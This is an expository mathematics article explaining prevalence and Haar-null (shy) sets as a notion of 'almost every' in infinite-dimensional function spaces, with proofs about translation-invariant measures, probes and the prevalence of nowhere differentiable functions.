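# Prevalence, shyness and Haar-null sets: "almost every" in infinite-dimensional function spaces

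## Why function spaces have no uniform measure

Prevalence is a definition of "almost every" for infinite-dimensional vector spaces, especially spaces of functions. In n-dimensional space Rⁿ, a property holds for almost every point if the exceptions have zero Lebesgue measure, the precise version of length, area and volume. An infinite-dimensional space of functions has no such measure, so "almost every function" has no ready meaning. Christensen gave it one in 1972, and Hunt, Sauer and Yorke independently arrived at the same notion in *Prevalence* (1992), as Elekes and Nagy (2016) recount in their survey *Haar null and Haar meager sets*. Christensen called the negligible sets "Haar zero sets", though they are now usually called "Haar null". Hunt, Sauer and Yorke called the same sets "shy" and their complements "prevalent".

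Several fields need such a notion. Hunt and colleagues open with eight statements they want to make precise, one of which is that almost every continuous function on [0,1] has no derivative anywhere. Economists need it when they let people's preferences vary. In *Genericity with Infinitely Many Parameters*, Anderson and Zame (2001) give the space of preferences over finitely many goods as an example of an infinite-dimensional parameter space with no analogue of Lebesgue measure.

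### Functions as points

A vector space is a collection of objects that one can add together and multiply by real numbers without leaving the collection. The continuous functions on [0,1] form a vector space called C([0,1]), in which each point is a function. The distance between two functions is the largest vertical gap between their graphs, so x and x² are 1/4 apart (the gap is largest at x = 1/2). The space has infinitely many dimensions because no finite list of functions yields all the others by adding and scaling.

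The sequence space ℓ² is easier to calculate with. Its points are the infinite sequences whose squared entries have a finite sum, such as (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...) but not (1, 1, 1, ...). A sequence is also a function, since it assigns a number to each positive integer. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between two sequences is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. The basis vector eₙ is the sequence with 1 in place n and 0 everywhere else.

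A space is complete when every sequence whose terms eventually get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit inside the space. C([0,1]) and ℓ² are complete, but the rational numbers are not, since the sequence 3, 3.1, 3.14, ... converges to π, which is not rational. A "function space" here always means a vector space of functions with a complete metric (a notion of distance). A space is separable when it has a countable dense subset, meaning a set that can be listed and that comes arbitrarily close to every point. The polynomials with rational coefficients are such a subset of C([0,1]). Spaces that are both complete and separable are called Polish spaces.

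A set is compact when every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. The interval [0,1] is compact, but the closed ball of radius 1 in ℓ² is not. The ball contains the sequence e₁, e₂, e₃, …, whose terms are all at distance √2 from each other, so no subsequence converges. This lack of compactness causes most of the problems below. For a compact set X, C(X) is the space of continuous functions on X with the same largest-gap distance.

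The Borel sets are those that one can build from open sets (sets that contain a small ball around each of their points) by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. For example, the set of rational numbers is Borel because it is a countable union of single points. A measure gives each Borel set a size, possibly zero or infinite, so that the sizes of countably many disjoint sets add up to the size of their union. A probability measure gives the whole space size 1. Function spaces have many probability measures. A simple one is the distribution of a constant function whose value is the roll of a die. A richer one is Wiener measure, which describes the path of a particle in Brownian motion as a random point of C([0,1]).

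A set of real numbers has Lebesgue measure zero when, for every ε > 0, countably many intervals of total length at most ε cover it. The rationals have measure zero because we can list them as q₁, q₂, q₃, ... and put an interval of length ε/2ᵏ around each qₖ, so that the lengths add up to ε.

A utility function gives each outcome a real number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. If there are three outcomes, a utility function is a point of R³, and "almost every utility function" can mean Lebesgue almost every point. Suppose instead that the outcome is the share of a prize that someone receives, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Every continuous utility function is then a point of C([0,1]). For example, √x represents someone who prefers half the prize for certain to a coin toss for all of it, and x² represents someone who prefers the coin toss. Lebesgue measure is not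 defined on C([0,1]), so "almost every" cannot have the same meaning there.

### Packing balls into a ball

Lebesgue measure is uniform because it is invariant under translation. Adding a fixed vector v to every member of a set S in Rⁿ gives a translate of S, written S + v, which always has the same volume as S. Suppose some measure on ℓ² were also invariant under translation and gave the unit ball, the ball of radius 1 around the origin, a finite volume.

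The balls of radius 1/4 centred at e₁/2, e₂/2, e₃/2, ... are disjoint, because any two centres are √2/2 apart, which is more than the sum of the two radii, 1/2. They all lie inside the unit ball, since none of their points is farther than 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 from the origin. They are translates of one another, so they all have the same volume. Their total volume is at most that of the unit ball, which is finite, and since there are infinitely many of them, each must have volume zero.

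Because ℓ² is separable, it has a countable dense subset, such as the sequences with finitely many non-zero entries, all rational. The balls of radius 1/4 around the points of this subset cover ℓ². Each is a translate of the balls above and so has measure zero, and since there are countably many of them, the whole space has measure zero. The same argument with smaller balls shows that any non-zero translation-invariant measure on ℓ² gives every ball infinite measure, however small the ball.

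The argument does not work in Rⁿ, because Rⁿ has only finitely many basis vectors. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 1/4 has 4⁻¹⁰ times the volume of the unit ball, so ten such balls, one for each basis vector, fill only about one part in 100,000 of it.

Eldredge (2016), in *Analysis and Probability on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, extends the proof from ℓ² to every separable infinite-dimensional Banach space (a complete vector space in which each vector has a length), including C([0,1]). Instead of perpendicular basis vectors, he uses Riesz's lemma: for any closed subspace smaller than the whole space, some vector of length at most 1 lies more than 1/2 away from it. Choosing such vectors one after another gives infinitely many centres, each more than 1/2 from the others. *A convenient setting for infinite-dimensional analysis* (2024) contains a version of the proof that replaces translation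 invariance with a weaker assumption, that balls of equal radius have equal measure.

The result is sometimes stated too strongly. *Asymptotic and nonlinear geometries of Banach spaces and their interactions* (2025) includes an exercise stating that such a measure is "either infinite for all sets or zero for all sets". Counting measure, which gives each set its number of elements, is a counterexample because it is translation-invariant and gives a single point the value 1. But it gives every ball the value infinity, so Eldredge is right to call it useless for analysis. The theorem concerns open sets, which is enough to rule out a uniform volume.

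### A weaker hope

The definition of "almost every" depends only on which sets are null (have measure zero), not on the sizes of other sets. A measure might therefore suffice if its null sets stay null under translation, even if the measures of other sets change. Such a measure is called quasi-invariant. The Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution on the line is an example. Shifting it changes the probability of most intervals, but its density is positive everywhere, so its null sets are exactly the Lebesgue null sets both before and after the shift.

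Eldredge explains the difference with dice. A fair die and a die that shows 6 half the time have the same null events, and no number of rolls can tell them apart with complete certainty. But a single roll can distinguish a die that shows only even numbers from one that shows only odd numbers. Two measures are "mutually singular" if, like those of the second pair of dice, each gives probability one to a set that the other gives probability zero.

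In finite dimensions, quasi-invariance is enough to determine which sets are null. Umemura's 1964 doctoral thesis, *Measures on dimensional vector spaces*, shows that every nonzero quasi-invariant measure on Rⁿ has the same null sets as Lebesgue measure, provided that it is σ-finite (the space is a countable union of sets of finite measure). But Sudakov proved in 1959 that an infinite-dimensional, locally convex topological vector space, such as any infinite-dimensional Banach space, has no nonzero σ-finite quasi-invariant Borel measure.

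Hogbe Nlend's *On quasi-invariant measures in topological vector spaces* (1997) contains a proof short enough to give here for ℓ² or C([0,1]). Suppose such a measure exists and is nonzero.

1. Some compact set K has positive measure, and one may take K to be convex and symmetric about the origin.
2. Let L be the union of K, 2K, 3K and so on. It is a vector subspace of positive measure. It cannot be the whole space: if it were, some multiple of K would contain a ball, and closed balls in infinite dimensions are not compact.
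3. So there is a vector w outside L. The translates L + tw, one for each real number t, are disjoint from one another, and by quasi-invariance every one of them has positive measure.
4. That makes uncountably many disjoint sets of positive measure. A set of measure 1 has room for fewer than n disjoint pieces of measure above 1/n, whatever n is, and so for only countably many pieces of positive measure in all. The same holds for any σ-finite measure, which is a contradiction.

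The Cameron–Martin theorem shows how the failure looks for a particular measure. Draw infinitely many independent numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, ... from the standard bell curve. This gives a probability measure on the space of all real sequences. Now add a fixed sequence h = (h₁, h₂, ...) to the result. In n dimensions the shifted distribution has, relative to the original one, the density

exp(h₁x₁ + ... + hₙxₙ − ½(h₁² + ... + hₙ²)),

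which is always positive. As n grows, the sum of squares in the exponent either settles down or goes to infinity, and the theorem (in Eldredge's presentation) turns on which of the two happens. If the squares of h have a finite sum, the shifted measure has the same null sets as the original. If they do not, the two are mutually singular, and there is nothing in between.

The second case is easy to check for the shift h = (1, 1, 1, ...). By the law of large numbers, the running average of the xᵢ tends to 0 with probability one. Translating the set of sequences with this property by h gives the set of sequences whose average tends to 1, which has probability zero, so whether a property holds almost surely can depend on the choice of origin.

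The harmless shifts are also rare. They are exactly the points of ℓ², which has probability zero under the measure because the average of the xᵢ² tends to 1, making their sum infinite. Every Gaussian measure on a separable Banach space has such a set of harmless shifts, called its Cameron–Martin space, which *An Introduction to Stochastic PDEs* (2009) describes as precisely the directions in which translation preserves the null sets. For Wiener measure, it consists of the functions that start at zero and have a square-integrable derivative. It contains the gambler's utility function x² from above but not the cautious person's √x, whose slope is too steep near zero. So if "almost every utility function" means "with probability one under Wiener measure", adding x² to every function preserves which sets contain almost every function, but adding √x does not.

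### What a substitute should keep

Because neither kind of measure is available, Hunt and colleagues list four properties of measure zero that a substitute should preserve.

1. A null set has no interior: it contains no ball, so "almost every" implies "dense".
2. Every subset of a null set is null.
3. A countable union of null sets is null.
4. Every translate of a null set is null.

By the third demand, if each of countably many conditions holds for almost every function, then almost every function satisfies them all. Wiener measure violates the fourth, as the shift by √x shows. Even on the line, the four demands do not determine which sets have measure zero, because the countable sets also satisfy all of them. *Prevalence* (Ott and Yorke, 2005), a later survey with the same main title, therefore adds a fifth demand, that the large sets in Rⁿ be exactly those whose complement has Lebesgue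 measure zero.

Long before 1972, mathematicians had a notion that has the first four properties on the list in every complete metric space. A set is nowhere dense if its closure (the set together with all its limit points) contains no ball. A meager set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A set is residual if its complement is meager, or equivalently if it contains a countable intersection of open dense sets. Baire introduced the idea in 1899, and his category theorem gives the first property, since it implies that a residual subset of a complete metric space is dense. The definition uses no measure, so it works in C([0,1]) as well as on the line. Banach proved that nowhere differentiable functions exist by showing that they form a residual set. In much of the literature, a "generic" property is one that holds on a residual set.

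Residuality fails the fifth demand, as the interval trick for the rationals shows. As before, let U(ε) be the union of open intervals of length ε/2ᵏ around each rational qₖ. It is open, it is dense because it contains every rational, and its total length is at most ε. The intersection of U(1), U(1/2), U(1/3) and so on is therefore residual by definition. It also has length zero, because it lies inside U(1/n) for every n and so has length at most 1/n. A number drawn at random from [0,1] thus has probability zero of belonging to this set, even though a "generic" real number belongs to it.

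The same split appears in less contrived questions. For Lebesgue almost every number in [0,1], the share of 1s among the first n binary digits tends to 1/2. Ott and Yorke construct a residual set of numbers for which that share comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. A reader who took "generic" to mean "likely" would expect the share of heads in a long run of fair coin tosses to behave this way.

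Anderson and Zame regard topological genericity as the less compelling notion, which economists adopted because they lacked a measure. It remains widely used, partly because it is often easier to establish. For example, *The Set of Universal Interpolating Functions is Nowhere Dense* (2026) establishes the topological result in its title but leaves open whether such sets are also shy. To show that a set is shy, Hunt and colleagues require only a probability measure, supported on a compact set, that assigns zero to every translate of the set. This measure does not have to treat the whole space evenly.

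## Shy and prevalent sets

Suppose a person's utility function f is in C([0,1]). The person is indifferent between the outcomes 0 and 1 when f(0) = f(1). Let S be the set of all such functions. If we draw a number c uniformly from [0,1] and add the function cx to f, the difference between the two utilities becomes f(1) − f(0) + c, which is zero for at most one value of c. So for every f, the new function lies outside S with probability one. The uniform distribution on the line segment of functions cx therefore gives every translate of S probability zero, which makes S shy.

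### The definition of 1992

Hunt and colleagues work in a vector space V with a complete metric, in which addition and multiplication by numbers are continuous. They call a measure μ on V transverse to a Borel set S if it meets two conditions:

1. Some compact set U has a measure μ(U) that is positive and finite.
2. μ(S + v) = 0 for every vector v in V.

A Borel set is shy if some measure is transverse to it, and any other set is shy if it lies inside a shy Borel set. A set is prevalent if its complement is shy, and a property holds for almost every element of V if the set of elements with that property is prevalent. The mathematician John Milnor suggested the word "shy".

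Restricting a transverse measure μ to U and dividing by μ(U) gives a probability measure on a compact set that still assigns zero to every translate of S. Allowing only such measures would therefore produce the same shy sets. Hunt and colleagues allow others because the easiest measure to calculate with is often Lebesgue measure on a line or plane inside V (a "probe"), and that measure is infinite.

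The definition breaks down without the first condition. *The Set of Universal Interpolating Functions is Nowhere Dense* gives a shorter definition that requires only that the whole space have positive measure. Consider the measure on the real line that assigns 0 to every meager Borel set and infinity to every other Borel set. It is countably additive, and translates of meager sets are meager, so under the shorter definition every meager Borel set would be shy. Every Borel set of length zero would also be shy, because all its translates have Lebesgue measure zero. But the line is the union of a residual set of length zero and its meager complement, so two shy sets would cover it. The 1992 definition excludes this measure because the measure takes no value between 0 and infinity.

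### Christensen's definition

Twenty years earlier, Christensen had started from groups instead of vector spaces in *On Sets of Haar Measure Zero in Abelian Polish Groups*. The members of an abelian group can be added and subtracted, in any order, but not necessarily multiplied by real numbers. The group is Polish if it is a Polish space and addition is continuous. Examples include every separable function space and the set of all infinite sequences of integers.

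In a locally compact group, such as Rⁿ or the circle, every point has a compact neighbourhood. These groups have a translation-invariant measure, called Haar measure, that generalizes Lebesgue measure. Infinite-dimensional function spaces are not locally compact and have no Haar measure. Christensen's idea was that the sets of measure zero are almost as useful as the measure itself. A description of these sets that does not mention Haar measure would also make sense on groups without one.

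Christensen's definition applies to universally measurable sets. A set is universally measurable if, for every Borel probability measure μ, it differs from some Borel set only by a subset of a Borel set of μ-measure zero. Christensen calls such a set A a Haar zero set if some probability measure assigns measure zero to every translate of A. This is the second condition in the 1992 definition, but the two definitions cover different sets and spaces.

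Every Borel set is universally measurable, so in a separable space every shy set lies inside one of Christensen's Haar-null sets. However, a Haar-null set in Christensen's sense need not be shy. If A is universally measurable and μ(A + v) = 0 for every v, then each A + v lies inside a Borel set of μ-measure zero, but that Borel set may depend on v. The 1992 definition requires a single Borel set that contains A and has only null translates. Elekes and Vidnyánszky (2013), in *Haar null sets without Gδ hulls*, proved that every abelian Polish group that is not locally compact has a set that is null in Christensen's sense but lies inside no such Borel set. Dougherty had earlier reached the same conclusion assuming the continuum hypothesis or Martin's axiom, neither of which follows from the standard axioms of set theory. The difference rarely matters in practice because, as Elekes and Vidnyánszky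 point out, the sets in almost all applications are Borel.

Christensen also does not require a compact set of positive measure. In a separable complete space this makes no difference, because every probability measure there gives positive probability to some compact set. This is not guaranteed in non-separable spaces, such as the space of all bounded sequences, so the first condition of 1992 is a real restriction there. Less is known about non-separable spaces. Call a set locally shy if every point of the space has a neighbourhood whose intersection with the set is shy. In a separable space every locally shy set is shy, because countably many of these neighbourhoods cover the space. Hunt and colleagues left open whether this is also true in the space of bounded sequences. *Null Sets and Essentially Smooth Lipschitz Functions* (Borwein and Moors, 1998) extended the notion of a null set to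 every abelian topological group with a complete metric, separable or not.

Hunt and colleagues did not know of Christensen's work when their paper appeared in October 1992. J. Borwein, N. Kalton and R. Dudley told them about it, and they published an addendum in 1993. They wrote there that Christensen's definition is equivalent to theirs in the separable case, which is true of Borel sets but, as the later theorem shows, not of all sets. They also wrote that Christensen had mainly wanted to extend Rademacher's theorem to Banach spaces. The theorem says that a function between Euclidean spaces is differentiable almost everywhere if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Hunt and colleagues instead wanted to prove that almost every function or dynamical system in a particular space has a given property, and they saw their contribution as making explicit how Lebesgue measure on finite-dimensional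 subspaces helps to prove this.

### Who chooses first

Ott and Yorke suggest thinking of the transverse measure as a family of random perturbations. Almost every function has a certain property if there is a probability distribution μ such that, for every starting function f, the perturbed function f + p has the property with probability one when p is drawn at random from μ. The choice of μ may not depend on f.

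In the opening example, μ is the distribution of cx. An adversary who wants the perturbed function to satisfy f(0) = f(1) can start from −x/2, but this works only if c is exactly 1/2.

The order of the moves is essential. If the adversary had to reveal f first, the other player could take any function g that has the property and choose the distribution that gives the perturbation p = g − f probability one. Then f + p would always equal g, so every non-empty set would count as prevalent. Without an adversary, the definition would reduce to probability one under a single measure. Whether a property holds for "almost every" function could then depend on the choice of origin, as it does with Wiener measure.

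Because μ is chosen before the starting function, the perturbation also has to be properly random. If μ gives a single function p probability one, the adversary can take any function g without the property and start from g − p, which the perturbation turns into g. Such a measure is transverse only to the empty set. Roughly speaking, a more spread-out measure is transverse to more sets.

### The five axioms

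Ott and Yorke turn the five demands from the previous section into axioms for large sets, which they call "generic". The first four require that every generic set be dense, that any set containing a generic set be generic, that every countable intersection of generic sets be generic, and that every translate of a generic set be generic. The fifth requires agreement with Lebesgue measure in Rⁿ.

Prevalent sets satisfy all five axioms. The second holds because every subset of a shy set is shy. The fourth holds because S and S + v have the same translates, so the same measure is transverse to both. The other three need proofs. In each proof, one can assume that the shy sets are Borel, since every shy set lies inside a shy Borel set.

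**Density.** The perturbations can be arbitrarily small. Let μ be a probability measure that is transverse to S and supported on a compact set U, and let ε > 0. Since U is compact, finitely many balls of radius ε cover it, and at least one of them must have positive measure. Restricting μ to the part of U inside the closure of that ball and rescaling gives a probability measure that is still transverse to S and is supported on a compact set of diameter at most 2ε.

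Now suppose that S contains a ball of radius r. Choose a transverse probability measure on a compact set of diameter less than r. Some translate of the ball covers the compact set, so the same translate of S has measure 1, which contradicts transversality. So a shy set contains no ball, and its complement is dense.

**Agreement with Lebesgue measure.** If a set S ⊂ Rⁿ has Lebesgue measure zero, then so does every translate of S. The uniform distribution on the unit ball is therefore transverse to S, so S is shy.

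For the other direction, let μ be a probability measure transverse to S. Consider the pairs (x, y) for which x + y lies in S, and measure them by using μ for x and λ for y. If one fixes y, the suitable values of x form the set S − y, which has μ-measure zero. If one instead fixes x, the suitable values of y form the set S − x, which has the same Lebesgue measure as S. Tonelli's theorem says that, for non-negative functions and σ-finite measures, both orders of integration give the same total. Therefore

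0 = ∫ μ(S − y) dλ(y) = ∫ λ(S − x) dμ(x) = λ(S).

The last step holds because μ has total mass 1. Christensen proves the corresponding result for every locally compact group in the same way, with Haar measure in place of λ. The proof also shows that if any measure is transverse to a Borel set in Rⁿ, then Lebesgue measure is too.

To prove that a countable intersection of prevalent sets is prevalent, we take complements and show that a countable union of shy sets is shy. We start with two shy Borel sets S and T, and let μ be transverse to S and ν transverse to T. We perturb by p + q, where p is drawn from μ and q is drawn independently from ν. The distribution of p + q is the convolution of μ and ν, written μ ∗ ν.

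Let f be any starting function. Once q is known, f + q is just another function that the adversary could have chosen, so adding p gives a function outside S with probability one. This is true for every q, so f + p + q lies outside S with probability one. Exchanging the roles of p and q shows that it also lies outside T with probability one. In symbols, Fubini's theorem gives

(μ ∗ ν)(S + v) = ∫ μ(S + v − y) dν(y) = 0

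for every v, because the integrand is always zero. So μ ∗ ν is transverse to both S and T and hence to their union.

The same trick lets one ignore a shy set of starting functions. Suppose that μ(S + v) = 0 for all v outside a shy set. Some other random perturbation moves any f out of this exceptional set with probability one. Adding a perturbation drawn from μ then gives a function outside S, again with probability one. Hunt and colleagues call such a measure μ "essentially transverse", and S is shy whenever one exists.

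Infinitely many shy sets S₁, S₂, S₃, ... require infinitely many perturbations, whose sum might not converge. The proof therefore makes the perturbations shrink quickly enough for the sum to converge. It uses a metric that does not change under translation, such as the largest gap |f(x) − g(x)| between two functions f and g in C([0,1]).

1. For each n, choose a probability measure μₙ that is transverse to Sₙ and sits on a compact set Uₙ of diameter at most 2⁻ⁿ. Translate it so that Uₙ contains the origin. Every perturbation in Uₙ then has distance at most 2⁻ⁿ from zero.
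2. Draw p₁, p₂, p₃, ... independently from these measures. All the terms after pₙ together move the sum by at most 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ + 2⁻ⁿ⁻² + ... = 2⁻ⁿ, so the partial sums get arbitrarily close to one another. Because V is complete, they have a limit p in V.
3. The product of the sets U₁, U₂, U₃, ... is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, and the sum depends continuously on its terms. So p always lies in one compact set, and its distribution μ is an admissible measure.
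4. Fix n and any starting function f. Once all the perturbations except pₙ are known, f plus their sum is again a possible starting function. Adding pₙ gives a function outside Sₙ with probability one. So μ is transverse to every Sₙ and therefore to their union.

The proof of the axioms first uses completeness in the second step, and the theorem is false without it. The space of all polynomials on [0,1] with the largest-gap distance is a counterexample. It is not complete, since a sequence of polynomials can converge to a function such as eˣ. Let Sₙ be the set of polynomials of degree at most n, and let the perturbation be cxⁿ⁺¹ with c uniform on [0,1]. For any starting polynomial, at most one value of c gives a polynomial in Sₙ, so each Sₙ would be shy. But together these sets contain every polynomial. The proof fails because an infinite sum of small polynomials need not be a polynomial.

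The theorem also needs the condition that a shy set lies inside a shy Borel set, as a construction in Christensen's paper shows. The axiom of choice gives every vector space a Hamel basis, a set of vectors such that every vector is a combination of finitely many of them in exactly one way. In an infinite-dimensional space V, choose distinct vectors b₁, b₂, b₃, ... from such a basis, and let Lₙ be the subspace spanned by all the basis vectors except bₙ, bₙ₊₁, bₙ₊₂, .... For any vector x, x + cbₙ lies in Lₙ for at most one number c, so the uniform distribution on the segment from 0 to bₙ gives every translate of Lₙ probability zero. But each vector in V is a combination of finitely many basis vectors and so belongs to some Lₙ. The union of the Lₙ is therefore all of V.

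At least one of the Lₙ is therefore not shy, since otherwise V would be. So Hunt and colleagues' remark that every proper subspace of V is shy holds for Borel subspaces but not for all subspaces. If the Borel condition were dropped, even the plane would be a countable union of shy sets. Elekes and Nagy cite a theorem of Davies that the plane can be split into sets S₀, S₁, S₂, ..., each with its own direction, so that every line in a set's direction meets that set in at most one point.

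### Where residual sets fail

Residual sets satisfy four of the axioms in a complete vector space but fail the fifth, as the intervals around the rationals showed. Hunt and colleagues give a less artificial example, which Arnold studied. A point on a circle at angle x moves at each step to the angle x + ω + ε sin x, where ω and ε are fixed numbers. For every ε between 0 and 1, the values of ω for which this motion has a stable periodic orbit form an open dense subset of [0, 2π], so a stable periodic orbit is generic in the topological sense. But the total length of this set tends to zero as ε does, so for small ε a value of ω drawn at random will probably not produce such an orbit.

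The Liouville numbers are an even more extreme case. These are the real numbers λ that fractions approximate so well that, for all positive c and n, some fraction p/q lies within c/qⁿ of λ. They form a residual set of Lebesgue measure zero.

This example carries over to C([0,1]). Let R be the set of continuous functions f for which f(0) is a Liouville number. The Liouville numbers contain a countable intersection of open dense sets of real numbers. For each of these sets, the functions whose value at 0 belongs to it form an open dense subset of C([0,1]), since adding an arbitrarily small constant to a function can move its value at 0 into the set. So R is residual. R is also shy, because if we add to any f a constant drawn uniformly from [0,1], the new value at 0 is a Liouville number with probability zero. A topologically generic utility function therefore assigns a Liouville number to the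 outcome 0, but almost every utility function, in the sense of prevalence, does not.

Hunt and colleagues claim that "almost every" is an appropriate phrase for a property that holds on a prevalent set. They allow that it may also suit some properties that do not hold on a prevalent set, so satisfying the five axioms does not make prevalence the only possible meaning of the phrase.

### Compact sets are shy

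Every compact set K in an infinite-dimensional space is shy. Hunt and colleagues prove this by finding a direction w such that every line parallel to w meets K at most once. In Rⁿ, by contrast, a compact set can have positive measure, as the closed unit ball does.

1. Consider all vectors of the form t(a − b), where a and b belong to K and t is a real number. If t is limited to the interval [−N, N], these vectors form a compact set, because they are the image of a compact set under a continuous map.
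2. A compact set in an infinite-dimensional space contains no ball. It is also closed, so it is nowhere dense.
3. Letting N run through 1, 2, 3, ... shows that the vectors t(a − b) form a meager set. By Baire's theorem they cannot fill V, so some vector w is not of this form.
4. Suppose a line in the direction w met a translate K + v in two different points, a + v and b + v. Then a − b would be a non-zero multiple of w, and w would have the form t(a − b), which is impossible.
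5. So every translate of K contains at most one point of the segment from 0 to w, and the uniform distribution on this segment gives it probability zero.

Although the result is about measure, the topological notion of size is useful here because it guarantees that w exists, so w need not be constructed.

Elekes and Nagy give another proof, which is closer to the ball-packing argument against a uniform measure. It uses Matoušková's criterion that a Borel set is shy if, for every δ > 0 and every ball around the origin, some probability measure on that ball assigns every translate of the set probability less than δ. The probabilities need not be zero, because a sequence of such measures can be convolved into a transverse one.

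In ℓ², the ball of radius r around the origin contains the points re₁/2, re₂/2, re₃/2, ..., any two of which are r/√2 apart. Since K is compact, finitely many balls of diameter less than r/√2, say N of them, cover it. Translating these balls covers any translate of K, and each ball contains at most one of the points. A point picked at random from the first M therefore lies in a given translate of K with probability at most N/M, which is as small as we like when M is large.

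The definition lets the measure depend on the set because compact sets in an infinite-dimensional space are shy. If a single measure μ were transverse to every shy Borel set in such a space, some compact set would have positive μ-measure, by the first condition of the 1992 definition. But that compact set is shy, so its μ-measure would also have to be zero. Therefore no single measure can play the role in an infinite-dimensional space that Lebesgue measure plays in Rⁿ, even if it is only required to be transverse to every shy Borel set.

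Compactness also makes some familiar classes of functions shy. For each L = 1, 2, 3, ..., the functions on [0,1] whose values lie between −L and L and whose graphs have no chord steeper than L form a compact subset of C([0,1]), by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem. The union of these countably many compact sets is therefore shy. It contains every function with a continuous derivative, so almost every continuous utility function lacks a continuous derivative. This result depends on the choice of space, since every utility function has a continuous derivative in the space of continuously differentiable functions, where the distance also takes account of the gap between derivatives.

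## Probes: proving that almost every function has a property

The standard way to prove that almost every function has a property is to find a probe. Hunt and colleagues call a finite-dimensional subspace P a probe for a set T if Lebesgue measure on P is transverse to a Borel set that contains the complement of T.

P consists of all combinations λ₁g₁ + ... + λₖgₖ of k fixed functions. If the exceptions form a Borel set, P is a probe for T when, for every function f, the function f + λ₁g₁ + ... + λₖgₖ lies in T for Lebesgue almost every choice of the k coefficients. This reduces a question about an infinite-dimensional space to whether, for each f, the coefficients that give a function outside T form a set of volume zero in Rᵏ. In the last section's opening example, the multiples of the function x formed a probe for the functions with f(0) ≠ f(1).

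A set that has a probe is prevalent, but a prevalent set need not have one.

### Three proofs with a line

**Integrals.** Let L¹ be the space of functions on [0,1] for which the integral of |f| is finite, with the integral of |f − g| as the distance between f and g. The constant functions are a probe showing that almost every function in L¹ has a non-zero integral. For any f in L¹, adding a constant λ to f adds λ to its integral, so f + λ has integral zero for exactly one λ, and a single number has length zero. The functions with integral zero form a closed set, because the integrals of two functions differ by at most the distance between the functions.

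The same probe works in C([0,1]) and in the spaces of k times continuously differentiable functions, since these also contain the constants. According to Hunt and colleagues, one advantage of probes is that a single probe can often be used to prove the same statement in many spaces.

**Sums.** For p ≥ 1, ℓᵖ is the space of sequences for which the sum of |aᵢ|ᵖ is finite. If p > 1, the sum a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + ... diverges for almost every sequence in ℓᵖ. The probe is the line through the harmonic sequence h = (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...), which belongs to ℓᵖ for every p > 1 although its own sum is infinite. If a + λh and a + μh both had convergent sums for different λ and μ, then their difference (λ − μ)h would have one too, which is false. So for any given a, the sum of a + λh converges for at most one λ. The statement is false in ℓ¹, where every sequence has a convergent sum, and the proof doesn't work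 there because h is not in ℓ¹.

In both examples the exceptions form a vector subspace, because sums and multiples of functions with integral zero also have integral zero, and the same holds for convergent sums. Nicolay's *Prevalence Theory* proves that every Borel subspace Y other than the whole space is shy. The proof uses any vector a outside Y. If x + λa and x + μa both lie in Y, then so does (λ − μ)a, and since a is not in Y, λ must equal μ. So the line spanned by a is a probe for the complement of Y.

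For example, almost every continuous function has no derivative at 1/2, since the functions that do have one form a subspace that does not contain a(x) = |x − 1/2|. The same argument works at any point, and there are only countably many rational numbers, so almost every continuous function has no derivative at any rational point.

The argument does not extend to all points at once, because [0,1] has uncountably many. The functions with a derivative somewhere also do not form a subspace. If w is continuous but nowhere differentiable, then xw(x) is differentiable at 0 and (1 − x)w(x) is differentiable at 1, but their sum is w.

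### Nowhere differentiable functions

Hunt (1994), in *The prevalence of continuous nowhere differentiable functions*, proved that almost every function in C([0,1]) is nowhere differentiable. No line can be a probe for this set. Suppose that a continuous function g spanned one, and start from f(x) = −xg(x). Then

f(x) + λg(x) = (λ − x)g(x).

This function is zero at x = λ, and its difference quotient there is −g(x), which tends to −g(λ) because g is continuous. So f + λg is differentiable at x = λ for every λ between 0 and 1. The bad values of λ therefore fill an interval for any choice of g.

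Hunt therefore used a plane, which Hunt and colleagues describe as the span of two functions g and h such that λg + μh is nowhere differentiable unless λ and μ are both zero. If two functions of the form f + λg + μh are differentiable at the same point x, then so is their difference. This difference is a combination of g and h, so its coefficients must be zero, and the two functions have the same λ and μ. Each point x therefore has at most one pair (λ, μ) for which f + λg + μh is differentiable there. But [0,1] has as many points as a square, so it remains to show that the set of all such pairs has area zero.

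One can do this by counting small intervals. Take, for example,

g(x) = Σ 2^(−k/4) cos(2ᵏπx) and h(x) = Σ 2^(−k/4) sin(2ᵏπx),

where k runs through 1, 2, 3, .... Weierstrass used series of this type to construct a nowhere differentiable function. These two are irregular at every scale: for some constant c > 0, the highest and lowest values of λg + μh on any interval of length ε in [0,1] differ by at least cε^(1/4) times the length of the vector (λ, μ).

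1. If a continuous function F has a derivative at x, then for some whole number n we have |F(y) − F(x)| ≤ n|y − x| for all y in [0,1]. For each n, the functions that satisfy this inequality at some x form a closed set. It is enough to show that these functions correspond to a set of pairs with area zero, since there are only countably many n.
2. Fix f and n, and cut [0,1] into N intervals of length 1/N. Suppose that two pairs of coefficients give functions that satisfy the inequality at points of the same interval. Each function varies by at most 2n/N on that interval, so their difference varies by at most 4n/N.
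3. The difference is also a combination of g and h, whose coefficients are the difference between the two pairs. If the pairs are a distance r apart in the plane, it varies by at least crN^(−1/4). So r is at most (4n/c)N^(−3/4).
4. The bad pairs for one interval therefore fit into a disc whose area is at most a constant times N^(−3/2). The N discs together have area at most a constant times N^(−1/2), which tends to zero as N grows.

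With g alone, the N discs would be N intervals of length about N^(−3/4). Their total length could be as large as N^(1/4), which grows with N, so this count would not show that the set they cover has measure zero.

In the three proofs with a line, each starting point had at most one bad coefficient. No choice of perturbations can achieve that here. *Differentiability of continuous functions in terms of Haar-smallness* (2018) proves that, for every continuous family of perturbations indexed by the Cantor set, there is a starting function such that the perturbed function has a derivative somewhere for uncountably many values of the index. The Cantor set is the uncountable set left after repeatedly removing the middle thirds of intervals.

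Hunt's theorem can also be proved without probes. Elekes and Nagy reproduce a later proof by Holický and Zajíček that uses Wiener measure as the transverse measure.

### Finer regularity needs more dimensions

The Hölder exponent of a function f at a point x₀ measures how regular f is there. It is the supremum of the values α for which some polynomial of degree less than α approximates f near x₀ with an error of at most a constant times |x − x₀|^α. For example, √|x| has exponent 1/2 at 0.

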